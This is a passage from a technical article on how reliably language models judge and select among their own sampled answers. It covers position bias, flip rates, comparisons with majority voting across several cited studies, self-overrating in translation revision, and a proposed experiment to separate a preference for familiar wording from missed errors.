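The JudgeBench column is closer to within-model selection, because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each of those pairs. The judges don't all favor the same position. When shown each pair in both orders there, GPT-4.1 mini chose whichever answer came first both times for 83 pairs and whichever came second for 16, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for 9 and 77 pairs, respectively.

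Flip rates also depend on the setup. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 17 judges with their built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Average flip rates were 9.9% on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. On the JudgeBench pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped 2.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 flipped 10.5% of the time, compared with 12.9% and 5.2% in the tests by Li and colleagues.

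Some verdicts would change even if the answers weren't swapped. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran each comparison ten times in the same order. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times for 92.5% of prompts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for only 76% to 82%. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), four small models judged 100 pairs again in the same order and changed no verdicts. When the answers were swapped, they changed between 19 and 47 verdicts each.

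### Why order weighs more between similar answers

Suppose the first position is worth 0.5 points and one answer is 3 points better than the other. Under the logistic function, the judge has a 97% probability of preferring the better answer when it comes first and 92% when it comes second. If the answer is only 0.2 points better, the probabilities are 67% and 43%, so the judge is more likely to prefer whichever answer comes first.

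*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found, in more than 150,000 judgments by 15 models, that the quality gap between the answers strongly affected position bias, while length affected it only weakly. The link between quality gap and position bias was weaker but still significant in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025), where models compared scientific papers whose review scores were closer or further apart. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested swaps together with other prompt changes, such as appeals to authority. On its alignment questions, verdicts flipped most often when the two answers came from the closely related models GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo.

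Samples from one model are often about equally good, so position can decide many of the choices among them. If the samples are independent, this doesn't favor wrong answers, because a wrong answer is as likely to come first as a right one. A judge that always picked the first would do as well as a single sample. Position bias therefore pulls pair accuracy toward 0.5 but can't push it below that. This doesn't hold for drafts within one response, because a later draft may correct an earlier one or make it worse.

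### Judging in both orders

The usual correction is to average the judge's probabilities over both orders, which can let a correct answer win even if it loses in one order. Suppose A is correct and the judge favors whichever answer comes second. When A comes first, the judge gives it a probability of 0.45 and picks B. When A comes second, the judge gives it 0.75. The average for A is (0.45 + 0.75)/2 = 0.60, so A wins.

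The stricter rule, which requires both orders to agree, would produce no winner here. That is reasonable when comparing two systems over many questions, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* does, but selection has to return an answer. Averaging the two orders picks A, because the judge preferred A in one order more strongly than it preferred B in the other.

Averaging over both orders improves accuracy only slightly. Li and colleagues' main judge, a commercial service called JEV that returns probabilities without text, flipped on 95 of the 1,850 pairs, or 5.1%. JEV gets about half of those right in a single order, so resolving every flip correctly would add about 2.6 percentage points, but averaging added only 0.8. GPT-6 Astra gained 0.3 points, and GPT-OSS 120B lost 0.4. The gains are small because judges tend to flip on pairs where they can't tell which option is better.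 The four small judges of Shaik and colleagues were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict held, but on only 47% to 51% of those where it flipped.

Judging in both orders also doubles the number of judgments, so a tournament among 64 candidates takes 126 instead of 63. One way to reduce this number is to try the second order only when the judge's confidence is low. This would work for JEV, which flipped on 46% of pairs when its confidence was below 0.6 but on only 3 of 1,293 when it was at least 0.9. It would work badly for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because about half of its flips occurred at a stated confidence of 0.9 or more. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another approach, which is to train judges with a reward for giving the same verdict in both orders.

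Rotating a list of candidates until each has appeared in every position is the equivalent of a swap. JEV picked the same one of four candidates in all four rotations for 87 of 100 prompts. Averaging the rotations didn't improve its accuracy, which was 72% with a single rotation and 70% with the average.

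## Experiments in which a model picks from its own samples

A few studies test within-model selection directly by measuring how often a model picks a correct answer from its own samples. This accuracy means little without two baselines. Comparing it with a random pick from the same samples shows whether the model's choice adds anything. Comparing it with a majority vote shows whether a judge was needed, since a judge that sees all the samples could pick the most common answer and beat a random pick without detecting any errors.

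### A broad test of older models

Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024, from LLaMA-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. For each question, a model wrote four answers, then read all four in a new prompt and gave the number of the one it judged best. The prompt also contained two or three worked examples. In one, Jen does sixteen triple-flips, Tyler flips in the air half as many times, and the question is how many double-flips Tyler does. The four candidate answers are 16, 12, 8 and 24. The example goes through each solution, points out the mistakes and picks 12.

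The baseline was the score of a random one of the same four answers. The paper counts 56 combinations of model and task, although one is missing because GPT-4 was the grader for that task. Choosing was significantly better than a random pick in only two of them, both on trivia questions. These are three of the results:

| Model | Task | Random pick | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | Trivia | 53.2% | 56.4% |
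| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | Grade-school mathematics | 42.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Grade-school mathematics | 93.6% | 94.3% |

The count of two probably understates the gains on trivia. LLaMA-2 13B gained 1.4 points, or about 250 of 17,944 questions. The paper uses McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed from wrong to right with how many changed from right to wrong. A net gain of 250 gives a p-value of at most about 0.03, however many answers changed, but the paper reports 0.07. The test may have used a smaller sample, but a gain of 1.4 points is small either way.

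Unless the scoring rule caused the losses, LLaMA-2 70B Chat must have favored wrong answers, because noise alone can't explain them. The rule gave any reply without a valid number the score of the model's worst candidate. If 5% of replies were invalid, this would account for at most about 2 of the 5.9 points that LLaMA-2 70B Chat lost. Some models gave invalid replies more often than that.

In a follow-up experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates with more obviously wrong ones. For trivia, they used correct answers to other questions, and for mathematics, they multiplied or divided the wrong number by 100. The models then chose much better, which suggests that they could follow the task but had trouble rejecting their own wrong answers when those were plausible.

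The mathematics version comes fairly close to separating a failure to detect errors from a preference for familiar wording. The judge's choices improved when one number was changed, even though that change leaves nearly all of the wording the same if the judge sees the full solution. The trivia version doesn't separate the two explanations. "Paris" is a wrong answer to a question about a chemical element, but it is also a very surprising one, so a judge that only preferred familiar text would reject it too.

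Neither giving more worked examples nor adding written explanations to them reliably improved the LLaMA-2 chat models' choices. Two Flan models did better than the rest. One of them, Flan-T5 XXL, raised its trivia score from 28.7% to 34.5% by choosing among its own samples. The Flan models were trained partly to fill gaps in text, whereas the others were trained to predict the next token. But Flan-T5 XXL's training data also differed, so it's unclear what explains its better result.

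The study includes no reasoning models, so its results are now out of date. It also has no majority-vote baseline, so it can't show whether the few gains came from choosing the most common answer among the samples.

### Reasoning models against a majority vote

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, added the vote but still used ordinary chat models. Each of their four models chose from three of its own samples, while the vote used four. On tasks with a definite answer, the vote beat choosing in 10 of 14 comparisons and tied in two. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o mini scored 38.4% by choosing, 40.4% by voting and 41.1% by answering once at temperature 0. A perfect judge would have reached 56.5%. The study doesn't report a score for a random pick.

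Li, Feng and colleagues propose instead that the model write a new answer after reading the three candidates. This did at least as well as choosing in all 24 combinations of model and task, and scored 42.2% in the GPQA example. They argue that training teaches models to write answers but not to compare them. But writing also gives the model another attempt at the question, and the new answer was sometimes right when all three candidates were wrong.

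They also found that the new answers had lower perplexity for the model than the chosen ones, at least for Llama 3 8B on chat instructions. They take this as a sign of confidence but warn against selecting by perplexity, citing earlier work in which picking the lowest-perplexity candidate did substantially worse than a majority vote. A judge that went purely by familiar wording would therefore choose poorly, even if all the candidates were its own.

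Reasoning models can beat the vote, as two of them did in the GenSelect experiments by Toshniwal and colleagues:

| Model | Random pick | Majority vote | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 60.0% | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 71.2% | 84.0% | 87.1% |

The lead over the vote is a net 12 of the 256 problems for QwQ and 8 for DeepSeek-R1, so its size is uncertain. The last column also took a lot of computing, because each model ran its tournament 32 times with the candidates in a new random order, and the researchers took the answer it picked most often. QwQ reached 72.1% with a single tournament, but only 69.1% with scoring each solution separately.

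In a fairer comparison, both methods used the same number of model calls. With 32 calls, QwQ reached 68.0% by voting over 32 samples and 71.9% with 16 samples and 16 rounds of choosing. DeepSeek-R1 reached 84.4% by voting and 87.1% by choosing. With eight calls, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better by voting.

Much of the gain over a random pick may still come from counting answers. The GenSelect prompt tells the judge to group the solutions by final answer, which makes the most common answer obvious. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found that models shown several candidates tend to follow the majority anyway. Only the gain over the majority vote requires more than counting. For QwQ, that gain is 4.6 of the 17 points between the majority vote and a perfect judge.

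The experiment says little about a taste for familiar wording, because the judge read only summaries, which for QwQ another model apparently wrote.

*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* shows how the result depends on the size of the model. Three Qwen3 models chose from eight of their own samples on problems from three mathematics competitions. These are averages over the competitions:

| Generator and judge | Random pick | Majority vote | Model's own choice | Perfect judge |
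|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% | 47.0% | 37.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.5% | 67.5% | 67.1% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% | 70.2% | 73.5% | 77.8% |

The smallest model did little better than a random pick and would have gained far more from a vote. The middle model matched the vote, and the largest beat it. There were only about 90 problems in total, so the differences of a few points are rough estimates.

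The researchers fixed the smallest model's failure by training it to choose, rewarding it whenever it picked a correct solution from a set in which at most half were correct. The trained judge reached 51.8% on samples from the untrained model, which is better than the vote, so a model of this size can learn to spot errors in those samples. The paper suggests that the untrained model was so used to solving problems that it struggled to follow the instruction to choose.

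In programming, where a vote isn't possible, choosing helped much less than in mathematics. Qwen3-8B scored 58.3%, compared with 55.8% for a random pick and 67.0% for a perfect judge. It recovered 22% of the possible gain, compared with 73% in mathematics. The paper attributes its smaller training gains in programming to noisier tests and to the many things that can go wrong in a program. The judge may also do better in mathematics because it can use agreement between the candidates.

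### JudgeBench and a model's own pairs

When a model compares only two answers, it can't choose by counting how many samples agree. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The researchers kept the questions on which it gave both right and wrong answers, discarded answers that were wrong only in their format, and paired a right answer with a wrong one, producing 350 pairs.

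They then repeated the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the author, which produced 270 pairs. These are the scores of the two models on both sets:

| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude looks much worse on its own pairs, but its pairs may simply be harder. To remove such overall differences, we can average the two scores on own pairs and compare them with the two scores on the other model's pairs:

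$$\frac{56.6 + 44.8}{2} - \frac{64.3 + 53.9}{2} = 50.7 - 59.1 = -8.4$$

A generally better judge or a generally harder set would shift both averages equally, so neither affects the difference between them. On average, the two models were 8.4 points worse at judging their own pairs. Treating the four scores as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 14 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

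Guessing would score only 25% under JudgeBench's rule for flipped verdicts, so Claude's 44.8% doesn't mean that it usually preferred the wrong answer. If its verdicts in the two orders were independent, it would need to be right 67% of the time in each order to score 44.8%. Converting all four scores this way shrinks the deficit on own pairs from 8.4 to about 6 points.

The rule heavily penalized models of that generation. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and two other commercial models changed more than 45% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. A judge with that flip rate could score at most 55% on JudgeBench, even if all its consistent verdicts were correct.

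A bigger problem is that each set contains only questions that the model that wrote its answers gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, and that model will probably be just as inconsistent when it judges. Suppose two equally good models each always answer 60% of questions correctly, are right half the time on another 20%, and always get the last 20% wrong. Suppose also that the questions one model finds difficult are unrelated to those the other finds difficult, and that each judges by solving the question again. On pairs from the first model's inconsistent questions, the first model picks the right answer 50% of the time. The second picks it 70% of the time, because it is always right on 60% of those questions and right half the time on another 20%. Both models would therefore score 20 points lower on their own pairs than on the other's, even with no preference for wording or authorship.

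Other results in the paper support this explanation. On the questions behind GPT-4o's pairs, Claude solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. Claude's lead as a judge could come entirely from being able to solve more of the questions. In programming, however, Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. This result covers only 42 pairs, but it suggests that a model can be able to solve a problem and still miss the bug in a program it didn't write.

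The Qwen3 experiments allow a similar comparison without the filtered questions, because every model judged samples for the same competition problems. The 4B judge reached 67.1% when choosing from its own samples and 70.8% when choosing from the 8B model's. The 8B judge reached 69.7% with the 4B model's samples and 73.5% with its own. Switching from the smaller model's samples to the larger one's raised both judges' results by about 3.75 points, so neither seems to have had special trouble judging its own samples. But the two models come from one family and probably share many tendencies and errors. A judge from another family might have done better on both sets.

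No similar comparison of own and outside pairs has turned up for current models, although their overall scores on JudgeBench are much higher. Tan and colleagues report 80.9% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest effort setting. Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, a page that collects published results, listed a top score of 84.2% in January 2026. Such lists may mix scoring rules. For example, *RTLC -- Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique* (2026) counts single verdicts, so guessing would score 50%. The scoring rule matters less for the newest judges, since some flip on only about 1% of these pairs.

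### Keeping a revision only when the model prefers it

A model can also choose between a draft and its own revision. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had models translate sentences into English from languages such as Yoruba and Igbo. In each of ten rounds, the model listed the errors in its current translation, wrote a revision, and kept it only if it gave the revision a better score. Translations started at 0 and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum of −25.

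A graduate student scored 50 of each model's Yoruba translations from before the first round and 50 from after the tenth. The table shows by how many points each model overrated its translations, on average:

| Model | Before revising | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in quality. An automatic measure did find that the translations became more fluent and easier to understand.

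One Yoruba sentence means that the researchers now have four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation included the phrase "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave it −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 had polished the phrase to "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" but had not corrected the meaning. The human rater still gave the translation −11, while GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

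Choosing the highest of several unreliable scores can make overrating grow even if the model doesn't favor its own style. Xu and colleagues also had LLaMA2-7B pick its best translation from up to 32 samples, and its overrating rose from 8.75 points with a single sample to 20.9 with 32. If all 32 samples deserved the same score and the model's ratings scattered around it with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest rating would be about 12 points too high on average, which matches the observed rise. This calculation ignores the upper limit of the scale. Random rating errors could therefore explain the growth, but not why models overrated their translations before choosing anything.

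Another test in the paper suggests that the models failed to detect some of their own errors. The researchers replaced the model's feedback with feedback from InstructScore, a separate program with access to a correct reference translation. This feedback gave the location and severity of the errors, but not how to fix them. Quality then improved from round to round. In the example, GPT-4 translated the part about the mice correctly after two revisions, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. GPT-4 could therefore correct the mistake once the feedback had located it.

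To test the effect of style, the researchers also had each model paraphrase 100 Yoruba translations from another system without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the original translations lower than they deserved. All the models scored their paraphrases more generously relative to quality, which had mostly declined. This fits a preference for the model's own wording. But paraphrasing can also remove awkward phrases that reveal a bad translation, so any judge might miss the errors. The study would have needed paraphrases by a different model to tell these explanations apart.

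### When the picks become training data

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers, scores them, and is trained in the next round to write more answers like the ones it scored highest. Yuan and colleagues proposed this in 2024. In their version, the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Jiang and colleagues point out that ordering such a pair correctly is easier than finding the single best answer, so their own negative result doesn't rule the method out. They also note that the method's gains shrank after a few rounds, which they suspect is due to weak judging.

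A preference too small to matter in a single choice can build up over several rounds of picking and training. Suppose a model writes in numbered steps 60% of the time, numbered steps make an answer no better, and the model picks the numbered version from 60% of mixed pairs. By the two-sample formula, 64.8% of its picks will have numbered steps. If training then makes the model use numbered steps as often as its picks do, the share among its picks rises to 69.4% in the second round and 81% in the fifth.

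Shared errors can build up in the same way, because training a model on its own picks makes it more certain of whatever it already tends to say. In the jacket example, choosing between two samples lowered the model's accuracy from 30% to 21.6%. If the model learns to imitate its picks and repeats the process, its accuracy falls to 12% after the second round and 4% after the third. On a question it gets right 70% of the time, the same three rounds raise its accuracy to 96%.

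Real training is messier than these examples, but related experiments show how length and style can drift. Jiang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of self-refinement, in which a model revises its own answers several times. When the task was to write sentences containing a list of given words, the revisions mostly grew longer, even when they added none of the missing words. Variable names in programs became longer and more descriptive, and reviews that the models were supposed to make positive became more and more positive. Yet when the same models compared a later version with an earlier one, they preferred the later one only 47% to 59% of the time, depending on the task.

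The drift toward longer text didn't require a strong preference for length, because the model kept adding things when asked to revise. Since these experiments involved no training, they don't show whether a self-rewarding model would learn the same habits. To find out, researchers could compare such a model with a copy trained on random picks from the same samples. If only the self-rewarding model's answers grew longer, its choices would be the cause.

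### An experiment that would separate wording from errors

An experiment has to vary wording and correctness independently to distinguish a model's preference for familiar wording from a failure to detect errors. It could take one right and one wrong answer that a model gave to the same question and rewrite each in two versions, one in the model's habitual wording and one in unusual wording. The same model would then judge pairs of these versions. A preference for familiar wording can change the result only when one answer in the pair has habitual wording and the other has unusual wording, while the model's ability to detect the error affects every pair of a right and a wrong answer.

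The table shows what four imaginary judges would do. Under the logistic function, a judge that sees the error gives the right answer a lead of 1 point, one that can't see it gives no lead, and one that shares the misconception gives the wrong answer a lead of 1 point. For judges with a taste for it, habitual wording is worth 1.5 points. Each figure is the chance that the judge picks the right answer:

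| Judge | Same kind of wording | Only the right answer is in habitual wording | Only the wrong answer is in habitual wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the error, no taste for wording | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Sees the error, prefers habitual wording | 73% | 92% | 38% |
| Can't see the error, prefers habitual wording | 50% | 82% | 18% |
| Shares the misconception, no taste for wording | 27% | 27% | 27% |

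The second and fourth judges both usually pick the wrong answer, so we couldn't tell them apart from the last column alone. Rewriting the candidates in a uniform style would help the second judge but not the fourth.

Pombal and colleagues found that a judge's own texts rarely contain wording it scores as unlikely, so ordinary samples can't replace the rewritten versions. Someone has to produce the unusual wording on purpose, and the rewrite may repair the error, add a new one, or read badly. People would have to check that the steps and the mistake are still the same, and a program could check the final answer. The habitual versions should be rewrites too, or the judge might only be reacting to the rewriting. The two versions should match in length, and each pair should appear in both orders.

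A second judge from another model family would help catch bad rewrites. If it rates the unusual versions just as low, even though they aren't unusual for it, they are probably just worse. This control needs rewrites that are unusual for one model but not the other, which may be hard to find because text that is familiar to one model tends to be familiar to others.

Pairs of correct answers, one in each kind of wording, would isolate the preference for wording. Wataoka and colleagues compared answers by their perplexity, but the answers came from different models and also differed in quality. Rewriting both answers in one style cuts self-preference by a third to a half, according to the summary in Żatuchin's study, but those answers also had different authors.

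No published experiment with this full design has turned up. JudgeBench would be a good starting point because it already has a procedure for finding right and wrong answers by the same model, but its 350 pairs would be too few. A study with 350 pairs in each arrangement could reliably detect only shifts of at least about 11 percentage points, by a standard calculation. Detecting a shift of 5 points would take about 1,600 pairs, or somewhat fewer if every question appears in all the arrangements. The model under test would also have to write new samples.
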